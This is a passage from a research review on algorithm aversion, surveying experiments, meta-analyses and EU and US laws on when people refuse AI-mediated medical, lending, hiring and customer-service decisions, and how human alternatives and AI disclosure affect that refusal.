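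Castelo and colleagues explain the gap by how objective people think a task is, meaning how much it depends on measurable facts rather than intuition. They could change this perception just by describing a task differently. When they presented forecasting a stock index as a matter of numerical indicators, participants' reliance on an algorithm averaged 0.41 on their measure, compared with 0.22 when they presented it as a matter of feelings. The gap nearly closed if participants had first read that algorithms can make art and recognise emotions. In the other field study, according to Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice drew more clicks when it told people that quantifiable data is the best way to choose whom to date.

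The advertisements are among the few tests in this section of people who didn't know they were in a study. But a wrong click has no consequences, and someone who scrolls past an ad for an algorithmic matchmaker gives up nothing they depended on. Castelo and colleagues also report that people trust algorithms less when the consequences are more serious, so people may be less willing to use one in medicine than for small matters.

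In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less likely to use healthcare from an AI than from a human, and would pay less for it. Participants were also less sensitive to differences in performance between providers when one was automated. Some experiments used real choices and others used hypothetical ones.

Longoni and colleagues attribute this resistance to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI will treat you as an average patient and miss what is particular about you. In later experiments, they found that resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual. It disappeared when the researchers described the care as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, and when the AI supported a human provider's decision without replacing it. These experiments support the existence of the bias that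 Yeun Joon Kim offers as a reason for mistaken refusals.

The last of those conditions matters for services like Utah's prescription trials. In a summary by NYU Stern, the business school where he teaches, Bonezzi suggests having physicians verify and endorse an AI's recommendations to win patients over. Doctronic's patients get this in the first phase of its trial, but mostly not in the third. If the experimental findings apply to the trial, some patients who were content in the first phase will object in the third, provided they know that physicians no longer verify most recommendations.

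A commentary on these experiments pointed out that participants preferred a human when the two providers had equal records, but most preferred the AI when they knew it had the better record. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI. They argued that people count automation against a provider, but that a good enough price or record can make up for it.

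Both sides are right, and I think they disagree mostly about emphasis. People who can see that the AI is better will often choose it. This matters for safety because it means the patients at risk of a harmful refusal are those who can't see that the AI is better or don't believe it.

### Refusing good news

Patients' responses to medical AI also depend on what it tells them. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* describes five studies by Gaczek, Pozharliev and colleagues of people's willingness to follow medical recommendations. People were less willing to follow an AI than a human when told their symptoms needed no care. The gap was smaller when they were told the symptoms were worrying and might need urgent attention. Participants found the AI's good news less trustworthy, and the effect was stronger in people who were very anxious about their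 health. Telling anxious participants that many other users were satisfied reduced the effect.

Most proposals for medical chatbots would have them send the worried well home, but these patients seem the least likely to go. Someone who doubts an all-clear still wants treatment. If a nurse is available, she ends up with an unnecessary appointment. Otherwise she may buy antibiotics from anyone willing to sell them, which rules out a licensed provider that follows the rules and has just told her she doesn't need any. Because she rejects the chatbot's advice after using it, a clinic that counts only people who decline to use it will miss her.

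Lending may have a parallel. In a 2026 paper with Liu and Häubl, Castelo reports that consumers with weaker applications are less receptive to algorithmic evaluation. If this holds for loan applications, people who avoid a lender's automated check are disproportionately those other licensed lenders would also turn down. That would make L larger than the average borrower's alternatives suggest. Some of these people would also have a sensible reason to refuse, because they expect the algorithm to reject them and hope a person might not.

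### How large the aversion is now

By 2025 there were enough experiments for several teams to pool their results. These analyses use Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary). A negative d here means people responded less favorably to AI than to the alternative.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people over two decades and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). If one person rates a human provider and another rates an AI, the human gets the higher rating about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no aversion.

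Converting this effect into a refusal rate requires some assumptions. Suppose 10% of people would turn down a service even from a nurse, attitudes follow a bell curve, and people refuse when their attitude falls below a fixed point. Shifting everyone's attitude down by 0.21 standard deviations raises the 10% to about 14%, so about 4.7% of the patients who would accept the nurse would refuse the chatbot. That is just under the clinic example's break-even rate of 5% when every refuser goes to the untrained healer. At d = −0.50, about 13% would refuse, well above the break-even rate.

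Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 effect sizes from 82,078 people and sorted them by whether people see the AI as more capable than humans at the task and whether they think the task calls for personal treatment. Where AI seemed more capable and personal treatment unnecessary, people preferred AI, with a d of 0.27. In all other cases they preferred humans, with a d of −0.50. Checking whether two drugs interact probably belongs in the first group, but diagnosing back pain probably doesn't, however accurate the AI actually is.

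Longoni's uniqueness neglect fits this scheme better than Castelo's distinction between objective and subjective tasks does. In supplementary analyses, Qin and colleagues had 13 people rate how analytical and how emotional 93 decision contexts were. No combination that used those ratings significantly predicted where people would prefer AI.

| Meta-analysis | Effect sizes | Participants | Result |
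|---|---|---|---|
| Zehnle and colleagues | 440 | 76,142 | d = −0.21 on average, approaching zero in the most recent years |
| Qin and colleagues | 442 | 82,078 | d = 0.27 where AI seems more capable and personal treatment unnecessary, −0.50 elsewhere |
| Srinivasa Raja and colleagues | 468 | 82,751 | less favourable response to AI on average |
| Li and colleagues | 287 | over 119,000 | small and decreasing reluctance |

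The last two rows come from *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026) and *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025). The four teams searched much the same literature, so their agreement on a mild average aversion is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be.

Srinivasa Raja and colleagues average over situations where AI replaces a human and situations where a company introduces AI into a process that did not use it before. They attribute the average dislike to a prejudice against AI. But replacing a nurse can displace her patients, while adding a chatbot where nobody was answering cannot, so we can learn little about either situation from the average.

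Results also vary widely around these averages. After removing outliers, Qin and colleagues estimated that, for tasks where people see little advantage in AI and little need for personal treatment, 80% of new studies would find a d between −1.12 and 0.17. The upper end is a mild appreciation of AI, while at the lower end, on the same bell-curve assumptions, over a third of the nurse's former patients would refuse.

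Some people may refuse to use an algorithm even if the average preference between humans and algorithms is exactly zero. For example, the average could easily be zero if a tenth of patients would never use a chatbot and the rest slightly preferred it. The break-even point depends on the people most opposed to using AI, but most of these experiments report group averages.

Still, Zehnle and colleagues found that responses to AI have grown less negative over time, especially judgements of its competence. They also found smaller effects in studies with more realistic designs, which suggests that artificial designs exaggerate the effect. The newest article in Qin and colleagues' collection dates from 2022, so their estimate of −0.50 describes opinions formed mostly before people had used ChatGPT. If appreciation depends on thinking that AI is more capable than humans, as Qin and colleagues argue,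 it should have spread since then.

A more recent experiment had a similar result. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) had people evaluate answers to factual and opinion-based economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. Antoniou separates two sources of aversion, a belief that algorithms are less able and a dislike of choosing them. Evidence of a good safety record can change the belief but not the dislike, and someone who refuses out of dislike may do so knowing that the alternative is worse.

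Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to AI with a body, while Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for software. This disagreement hardly matters for the services discussed here, which are mostly apps and telephone lines. Differences between settings matter more. Zehnle and colleagues found more negative responses in transport and public safety than in business and management.

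### Only two options on the screen

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers supplied both options, and neither was dangerous. Participants at Wharton who turned down the model made the forecasts themselves and lost about 40 cents on average. They could not pay an outsider who promised better forecasts from the admissions files.

The two-option design can overstate or understate refusal under forced automation. Someone who picks a doctor over an equally accurate AI may accept the AI without complaint when the only alternative is nothing. Or they may leave and find another human, licensed or not, which an experiment with no option to leave cannot record. The Facebook advertisements came closest to letting people leave, but Castelo and colleagues could only count clicks, not track what people who scrolled past did instead.

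If Longoni and colleagues are right that patients trade off humanity, price and performance, an untrained healer could appeal to them because he is human, he may be cheap, and his performance is hard for them to judge. Testing this would require adding a third option to the experiment, a human provider who is worse than both the AI and the nurse but whose faults are hard to see. Researchers could then remove the nurse and count how many people moved to him. Customers in Erlei's market could leave, but they couldn't switch to a worse seller.

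## Experiments and laws on keeping a human option

People who refuse an automated service may object to the machine itself or to having no alternative. Those who object to the machine need a human, which is expensive, while those who object to having no choice may be satisfied with a second app or a phone number, even if they never call it. Most laboratory studies of algorithm aversion can't separate these two objections because their participants always had a choice.

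### Objecting to the machine or to having no choice

In the 2000s, Dutch railway stations in smaller towns stopped selling tickets over the counter, leaving only machines. Reinders, Dabholkar and Frambach (2011), in *De invloed van gedwongen gebruik van technology-based self-service*, worked with the national railway to study how customers react to this. They asked 1,150 customers to imagine buying a ticket or looking up travel information, and randomly varied the options each customer had. Some could use only a station machine or only the internet, others had two options, and a third group could choose between the machine, the internet and a staffed counter.

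Ticket buyers with no choice rated the railway 3.14 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.36 for those with two options and 5.04 for those with all three. They were also more inclined to switch to another means of transport, at 3.99 out of 7 compared with about 2.6 and 2.5 for the other two groups. The researchers didn't ask which transport they had in mind. Those who meant the car would have been taking on more risk, like the parents in the child-seat calculation.

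Customers who could choose between a machine and a website responded about as well as those who could choose between a machine and a staffed counter. This is fairly strong evidence that, when buying a train ticket, people mostly object to having no choice.

Some of the customers with no choice could still turn to an employee if they needed one. The three researchers had already published the experiment in English as *Consequences of Forcing Consumers to Use Technology-Based Self-Service* (2008), whose abstract says this fall-back offset the harm of forced use, but it offset only part of it. For tickets, the fall-back raised the average rating of the railway from 2.66 to 3.73, a little over 60% of the way to the rating from customers with two options. For travel information, it closed just over half of the gap. Attitudes to the machine itself recovered by only about 40%. Reinders and colleagues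 don't report whether the fall-back made people less inclined to leave. It probably did, since choice affected that inclination only through people's attitudes.

Trampe, Konuş and Verhoef (2014), in *Customer Responses to Channel Migration Strategies Toward the E-channel*, showed 318 Dutch bank customers a letter about a new online chat service. In one version, the chat would replace the telephone line. In a second, customers could use either. The other two versions also kept the telephone line, but one offered a €10 discount for signing up to the chat and the other charged €10 for continuing to phone. Customers then rated their agreement with statements such as "I feel like acting against my bank" from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a reactance score.

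Reactance averaged 5.60 when the bank closed the telephone line and 3.30 when it kept the line open alongside the chat. Even customers who already contacted their bank only online scored 5.02 when the move was forced and 3.70 when it was voluntary. These groups had only 29 and 23 people, but the difference was statistically significant. Bank employees would have staffed the chat, so customers resented losing an option rather than having to deal with a bot.

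The charge for phoning produced a reactance of 5.21, not significantly different from closing the phone line. The discount for using the chat produced a reactance of only 3.78. In both cases, phoning left customers €10 worse off than using the chat, but they saw the charge as coercion and mostly tolerated the discount. If a clinic keeps its nurse but charges extra to see her, patients may react as if it had removed her.

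Feng, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding forced adoption of self-service technology*, similarly found that users who felt forced saw a threat to their freedom, thought worse of the technology, and were more inclined to switch provider. Reinders, Frambach and Kleijnen (2015), in *Mandatory use of technology-based self-service*, found that compulsory use had a more negative effect on customers with expertise in the service than on novices. *Attitudes to forced adoption of new technologies in public transportation services* surveyed passengers of a transport company that had closed its ticket counters, and linked their acceptance of the change largely to how well the new machines worked and how easy they were to use.

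All these studies predate current AI and concern ticket machines, websites and chat with human staff, none of which can misjudge a symptom or turn down a loan. They are good evidence of the drawbacks of removing a choice, but they can't show whether people would also object to the AI itself. Apart from the passenger survey, they rely mainly on imagined situations and stated preferences.

### A phone number that few people use

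Kinch's *When Self-Service Backfires* describes an experiment at an American credit union that was moving loan applications online and wanted more approved applicants to go through with their loans. Kinch and Ryan Buell of Harvard Business School randomly divided over 300 applicants into three groups. One heard nothing until the decision, one received text messages about their application's progress, and one received the same messages with a loan officer's phone number and an invitation to ask questions.

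People who got only the messages were slightly less likely to complete their loans. Adding the phone number raised completion from 64% to 80%. In a follow-up, Kinch and Buell found that progress reports made people more anxious by reminding them that somebody was judging them.

The pair then ran laboratory studies in which people invested an imaginary $100,000 for retirement. When markets were bad, investors who could chat with an expert or another investor felt better about their decisions and about the company, though few used the chat. The chat option made no such difference when the anxiety came from a stressful film clip unrelated to investing.

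If this carries over to AI-mediated services, a human route could prevent many refusals at little cost, because most people only want to know that it exists. However, the credit union's 16-point gain is imprecise because each group had only about 100 applicants. Kinch also doesn't report what became of the approved applicants who dropped out. Some may have borrowed from a worse lender, and some may have decided they didn't need the money.

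### Dislike of bots and dislike of being passed on

In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) designed experiments to separate the annoyance of dealing with a customer-service chatbot from that of waiting for a person. Participants chose between queuing for a live agent who always solved the problem and immediately reaching a chatbot that sometimes failed, in which case they then had to queue for an agent. They had to sit through some of their choices in real time before they were paid, so choosing the slower route could mean a longer wait.

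People had no preference between two routes that worked identically and differed only in whether a "chatbot" or a "live agent" came first. In one test 56 of 113 chose the human, and in another 49 of 100 did.

The reluctance appeared when the bot's route had two stages. In one version the researchers removed all mention of bots and humans and made every wait certain, so the routes differed only in having one stage or two. Participants picked the two-stage route about 4.4 times out of 11, while a person trying to save time would have picked it about 5.5 times. They picked it even less often when the second stage was uncertain. Labelling the first stage a chatbot had a detectable extra effect only when the researchers doubled the waiting times. Kagan and colleagues conclude that people mainly dislike the risk of being passed on to a second stage, and that dislike of algorithms adds to their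 reluctance when more is at stake.

The bots in these experiments were simulations that participants clicked through, with only a minute or so of waiting at stake. People avoided the bot a little more when research assistants played the live agents in real chats, so the simulations probably understate the dislike of bots. That dislike may be stronger still in a clinic.

A company can meet a requirement that customers can ask for a person by making them try a bot first, but this creates the two-stage queue that people avoid. Offering a person from the start prevents this. If the bot must come first, the company can move customers to the front of the queue for a person when the bot fails them. Kagan and colleagues estimate that giving these customers modest priority would cut staffing costs by 11.5% to 14.7%, because more people would be willing to try the bot.

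### What job seekers would choose

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers which of two hiring systems they would rather face, eight times each. The systems varied randomly in who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and which protections they offered. This method, called a conjoint experiment, infers from people's choices how much they value each feature.

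| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that a job seeker picks it |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 points |
| AI screens and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human will re-review a rejection (appeal) | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start (opt-out) | 12.9 points |
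| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 points |

Job seekers valued having a human decide about as much as removing two-thirds of the mistakes, and about twice as much as an opt-out. On this evidence, they object to the machine, and an opt-out alone won't fully satisfy them.

Other results suggest that people also value the choice for its own sake. The value they placed on an appeal barely changed between a 10% and a 30% error rate, though it should have risen if they wanted an appeal only to correct errors. The value of an opt-out was just as steady across error rates, and it was the same whether the AI decided alone or a human did. Someone who wanted to opt out only to avoid the AI should value the option most when the AI decides alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may see such procedures as a sign that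 an employer respects them. They also allow that respondents may have doubted that an appeal would work in a bad system. Another possibility is that respondents counted attractive features without thinking about how they fit together.

In one of the table's two kinds of human decision, the AI screens first and no human sees the applicants it rejects. Respondents liked this only 3 points less than the other kind, in which a human considers everybody. People may be reassured by a human who can't help them, which would lower refusal without making the service safer.

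The experiment had no option to reject both systems, so it can't show how many people would stay away. Some respondents (7.8%) questioned the legitimacy of AI hiring but still intended to apply to employers that use it. An employer that judged acceptance by the number of applications would overlook their doubts.

The preference for a human decision extends beyond hiring. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) gave 777 people four scenarios involving automated decisions. Participants preferred a human decision-maker in three of them. They valued human judgement and the ability to weigh things that can't be reduced to numbers. But few people seem to want AI removed altogether. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents in everyday life and work, average trust was 3.41 for human workers, 3.43 for humans and AI working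 together, and 3.02 for AI alone.

### Who has a legal right to a human

Europe has laws that require a human somewhere in the process and laws that let the affected person ask for one. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan is the standard example.

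The right has three exceptions. A company may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person or if the person explicitly consents, and anybody may do so if EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. When a law authorises the decision, that law sets the safeguards. This matters most to people claiming benefits, because they can't take their claim elsewhere. A fully automated decision that uses health data generally needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

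Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, which excludes most AI-mediated services, in which a doctor or loan officer considers the AI's output and then decides. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this exclusion in 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. If Doctronic renewed prescriptions in Europe, Article 22 would probably not apply while a physician approved each renewal, but it probably would once a physician checked only a sample. The company could then rely on patients' consent to the automated decision. However, the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, which is hard to argue when a patient's only alternative is to run out of medication.

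The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of changes to digital law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, regarded the proposal as weakening the safeguard. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the member states' first compromise text appeared to have dropped the proposal. The member states announced their agreed position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that three-way negotiations between the EU institutions come next. The existing Article 22 applies until those negotiations finish.

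The EU AI Act instead requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI for hiring and credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, and organisations that use them must assign competent staff to do so. The Act doesn't let the people affected opt out or call in the overseer. Overseers may also defer to the recommendation they are supposed to check, as Wang and colleagues point out. Ordinary customer-service chatbots are generally not high-risk. They must disclose that they are AI, but the Act doesn't require them to hand anyone over to a person.

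Most of these duties haven't started. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. It gives 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

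California's privacy regulator has written rules that come closer to a true opt-out. From January 2027, a business that uses automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in a significant decision must tell people beforehand and let them opt out. Significant decisions are those about lending and financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The rules cover only businesses above thresholds of revenue or data use, and they exempt government agencies and most non-profits. They also largely exempt medical records that health privacy law already protects, so they don't cover much of what happens in a clinic.

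A Californian business can also avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human with the power to overturn the decision. Wang's job seekers valued an appeal slightly more than an opt-out. But an appeal helps only people who have received an automated decision. Someone who would rather borrow from a neighbour than be judged by software never has a decision to appeal, so the opt-out is better at preventing displacement.

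New York City's rules on automated hiring tools require employers to commission a bias audit and tell candidates how to request an alternative process, but Wang and colleagues note that employers don't have to provide one.

Some American proposals apply to conversations, whether or not they involve a decision. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in 2025, would require companies to tell callers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them to a person in the United States on request. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises banks and lenders, announced in 2024 that it planned to let bank customers reach a human by pressing a single button, but it had not issued a rule when the administration changed in January 2025. California customers will also gain a right to a human service agent. These measures would help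 people stuck in a phone menu, but not someone an algorithm had turned down, unless the person on the line had the authority to reverse the decision.

Nobody can say how often people use most of these rights. California's have not taken effect, and the GDPR doesn't require companies to publish how many people ask for human intervention. The best available figures are on whether people even hear about an alternative. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for compliance with New York City's law and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice for candidates. A low count of requests under a law like that would be weak evidence of how many people wanted a human, since many might not know they could ask.

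### Whether patients should be able to refuse

The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should have a right to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning, on three grounds. First, physicians help patients form and act on their own values, for example in weighing a longer life against a more comfortable one, and an AI may not do this. Second, AI systems can be biased and opaque, so that patients can't tell whether a system works for people like them. Third, patients can have rational concerns about AI's long-term effects on healthcare and society. The third ground resembles Bender and Muldowney's case for refusing AI scribes, because it can justify refusing a system that would treat the patient well.

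Patients in most countries can already decline a test or treatment. Ploug and Holm's right adds something only if patients who decline an AI diagnosis can still get a human one, and somebody has to pay for it.

The bioethicist Iñigo de Miguel Beriain replied the same year. He agreed that the right should exist but thought it should rest on individual autonomy and social pluralism, because basing it on patients' rational concerns would require somebody to judge each patient's ideology or religion. He also proposed that the right give way when honouring it would make a physician cause unnecessary harm or provide futile treatment, when it costs too much, or when it deprives other patients of adequate care.

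The last limit is a claim about safety, and the invented clinic can show when it applies. Serious harms per 10,000 people are 40 with the chatbot, 50 with the nurse, 90 with no care and 240 with the untrained healer. Let h be the share of patients asking for the nurse who would go to the healer if the clinic said no. The rest would grumble and use the chatbot. Seeing the nurse spares the first group 190 harms per 10,000 and costs the second group 10, so the average benefit is:

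190h − 10(1 − h) = 200h − 10

This is positive if h is above 5%. But if the nurse is fully booked, and each of these appointments displaces a patient whom the chatbot can't help and who will go without care, that patient loses 40 per 10,000. The benefit then has to exceed 40 per 10,000, which requires h to be above 25%.

This supports de Miguel Beriain's worry, because a right to refuse can make a busy clinic's patients less safe overall even though it keeps some refusers from going to the healer. The threshold rises as AI improves, so if the chatbot's harms fell from 40 to 5, h would have to exceed about 36%. The threshold falls for patients whom the chatbot serves badly. If the nurse is safer than the chatbot for a particular group, as in Ploug and Holm's second ground, letting those patients see her helps them whether or not they would have gone to the healer.

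A clinic can't work out h from its appointment records. It would have to ask patients where they would otherwise go, which they may not answer honestly, or withdraw the nurse and track the patients who leave. Some patients would consider the calculation irrelevant. De Miguel Beriain argues that the right rests on autonomy, so a patient doesn't lose it by having a safe alternative.

The cost of the second route depends partly on its design. If most patients only want to know that the nurse is there, as Kinch's investors did with their experts, one nurse can reassure many people. If too many ask for her, the Dutch bank study suggests offering a discount on the chatbot before charging for the nurse. A charge would also fall hardest on patients drawn to the healer mainly by price.

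## Experiments and laws on telling people that AI is used

People can ask for a human only if they know that they are dealing with an AI. In most experiments, telling people only that AI is involved makes them less willing to use a service, although advocates of disclosure often also argue that openness builds trust. Only some further details about the AI partly restore that willingness. The experiments measure whether people would refuse, but none tracked whether they then went to another provider.

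### Doctors who say they use AI

Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, asked 1,762 American adults to imagine having moderate symptoms and thinking of seeing "Doctor M", a doctor of average experience. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups. One group read nothing about AI, another read that the doctor did not use AI "such as ChatGPT" at all, and the other two read that the doctor used it moderately or extensively to evaluate symptoms and decide on treatments.

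Participants then rated their intention to seek the doctor's help on a five-point scale, which Chen and Cui converted to evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 is the middle answer, and the scores are not percentages of people who would go. The average was 0.63 when the doctor didn't use AI, 0.50 when the description didn't mention AI, 0.34 for moderate use and 0.30 for extensive use. Trust in the doctor was also highest when the doctor didn't use AI.

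The drop from 0.63 to 0.30 is about one and a third steps on the five-point scale. The gap between the two groups whose doctor used AI and the other two is nearly 0.9 standard deviations, well above the 0.50 that Qin and colleagues found for tasks where people prefer humans. One reason may be that participants read that Doctor M relied on AI but nothing about any benefit. The gap was similar across ages, education levels and political parties, but smaller among people who used AI more often. Chen and Cui ran the survey in June 2024, when a third of participants said they did not use AI frequently at all, so the gap may have narrowed if people now use AI more.

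It made little difference whether the doctor used AI moderately or extensively. The difference between denying AI use and not mentioning it was larger, which is harder to explain. Some people may have suspected the doctor of using AI when the description didn't mention it, or the denial may have sounded like a promise of personal attention. Either way, a provider can gain by advertising that it uses no AI, and an untrained healer can often do so truthfully. Disclosure laws might strengthen this effect, because if every doctor who uses AI has to say so, patients can take silence as a denial.

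### How much the doctor leaves to the AI

In mid-2025, Jiang, Hou and colleagues (2026, *More AI, Less Care-Seeking*) asked 2,790 people in China to imagine consulting a family doctor with 15 years' experience about a persistent headache. Each person read one of seven versions. In one, the doctor relied solely on personal experience. The other six combined three levels of reliance on AI with two kinds of AI, a general one such as ChatGPT and a specialised medical one. Participants rated their agreement with "I am willing to continue being treated by this doctor" from 1 to 7.

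The doctor who used no AI scored 5.94. The others scored as follows:

| How the doctor uses the AI | General AI | Medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| It organises records or highlights abnormal results, and the doctor decides | 5.24 | 5.58 |
| It suggests a diagnosis or treatment, and the doctor checks the suggestion | 5.19 | 5.38 |
| The doctor follows its plan | 4.16 | 4.66 |

Letting the AI suggest a diagnosis lowered the doctor's average rating only slightly more than letting it sort the files. The rating fell much further when the doctor simply followed the AI, though it was still just above the middle of the scale. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that doctors rarely tell patients they are relying completely on AI.

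On a scale from 0 to 1, the Chinese doctor who used a general AI to sort records scored about 0.12 lower than the doctor who used none. In the American survey, Doctor M scored 0.29 lower for "moderate" use. The comparison is rough because the two surveys differ in country, date and question. The Chinese descriptions made clear what the doctor still decided, while the American ones did not. If that explains some of the difference, clinics would lose fewer patients by describing the doctor's part as well as the AI's.

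The medical AI did better at every level, but its label may not be the only reason. At the highest level, for example, the description also linked it to authoritative databases. The respondents were mostly urban, and over four fifths had at least a bachelor's degree. People with less schooling and fewer doctors nearby may have responded differently, and some of them have worse alternatives.

### Consent to a scribe in a survey

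Fuller explanations can reduce agreement further. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors and patients at a New York medical centre handled consent for AI scribes. After a brief explanation, 84 of 103 patients (81.6%) agreed to the use of an AI scribe. When the explanation gave details of the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved, 57 (55.3%) agreed.

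These patients were almost certainly answering a hypothetical question. The researchers used a commercial user-research app to recruit patients of the medical centre who said they had already encountered a scribe at an appointment. Each received $30 for an hour-long survey, and the two percentages are for a brief and an expanded sample of consent wording. Lawrence and colleagues write that the patients "consented" and don't state outright that the question was hypothetical, but people filling in an anonymous survey had no appointment to record. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking, repeats the figures as consent rates without mentioning the survey.

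Refusals in practice can be far rarer. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report from Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, in which under 0.5% of patients refused across more than 2.5 million uses when clinics gave standard notice, such as a sign or a spoken explanation. Few of those patients probably heard as much detail as the expanded wording gave. They may also have felt unable to object. One physician in New York asked the researchers, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" The 26-point drop is therefore better evidence of what worries patients about scribes than of how many would refuse one.

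The patients' main worry was their data. About 59% did not want the AI scribe's vendor to have it, and nearly all considered it important to know where the recording went and who could hear it. One wrote, "I would never see a doctor who uses this." That patient would leave the doctor altogether, but most people who refuse a scribe can keep their doctor. Even if 45% refused after a full explanation, safety would hardly suffer. An equally full explanation could do much more harm where a chatbot has replaced the nurse.

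O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which only 59% of general practitioners routinely sought patients' consent for AI note-taking, and only 66% had read the product's terms and conditions. One of the New York physicians thought that asking could make patients suspicious, because some responded by wondering why the doctor needed to ask.

### Patients who stay but say less

Someone who accepts an AI service can still withhold information when using it. In Lawrence's survey, 63% of patients said an AI scribe would not change their behaviour at a routine physical examination. But 35% said they were more likely to censor themselves when discussing mental health, 41% when discussing sexual health and 51% when discussing illegal activity. If a patient doesn't mention a drug she takes illegally, her doctor may prescribe something that reacts badly with it.

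Reis, Kim and colleagues found that people also tell a chatbot less than a doctor about ordinary symptoms. According to the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026), 500 participants wrote reports about an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms. Reports meant for a chatbot averaged 228.7 characters, compared with 255.6 for those meant for a doctor. The chatbot reports were also of lower quality, even among participants who had the symptoms at the time.

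The groups differed only in the supposed reader, so the belief that it was an AI caused the loss. An honest label can therefore make a chatbot less accurate, which lowers the safety gain G in the clinic example even if nobody leaves.

It is unclear how much accuracy is lost when users leave out information. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes an Oxford experiment in which almost 1,300 volunteers put medical scenarios to one of three chatbots. The chatbots did well when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. When the volunteers described the scenarios themselves, accuracy was below 35% for identifying the condition and about 44% for choosing the right action. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* reports that some users gave incomplete information, but the chatbots also misread details, and some users overlooked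 a correct diagnosis on the screen. The experiment did not test whether distrust caused the omissions, and its models, which included GPT-4o, are now several generations old.

The Würzburg researchers suggest showing people an example of a good symptom report and having the AI ask for missing details. This would help patients who write too little because they think a machine can't use the detail, but it would do less for those who fear that a company will get what they write.

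### Facts that win people back

Some details about an AI make people more willing to use it. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 American volunteers 16 pairs of labels each for an imaginary AI smartwatch that detects an irregular heartbeat. The labels varied in eight respects, such as whether they mentioned regulatory approval. For each pair, the volunteers chose which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use.

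Regulatory approval increased trust the most, raising the chance that people picked a device by 19 percentage points. When people chose a device to use, the most effective statement was that a healthcare provider checks the results. The table shows the effect of the four strongest items on the chance of choosing a device for use, in percentage points.

| Information on the label | Everyone | Routine check-up in the past year | No check-up in the past year |
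|---|---|---|---|
| A healthcare provider checks the results | 17.9 | 21.9 | 13.3 |
| The AI improves on usual care | 15.6 | 19.2 | 8.8 |
| High accuracy, compared with low | 14.9 | 18.9 | 7.0 |
| A regulator has approved it | 13.3 | 18.7 | 4.0 |

All four items had less influence on people who hadn't had a recent check-up, though that group had only about 100 people, so its figures are less precise. Regulatory approval raised use by only 6 points among people who had trouble reading health information, compared with 20 among the rest. These two groups probably have the weakest ties to licensed care, so the facts that reassure the average patient may do little for those most likely to end up outside licensed care.

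Zhu's results don't contradict Chen and Cui's. Both devices in every pair used AI, so the results show which AI people prefer, but not whether a good label would make an AI as attractive as a doctor who doesn't use AI. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, came closer to testing this by having 2,675 people choose between an AI and a human for a diagnosis. More chose the AI when they read that it had proved more accurate and that their own doctor favoured it.

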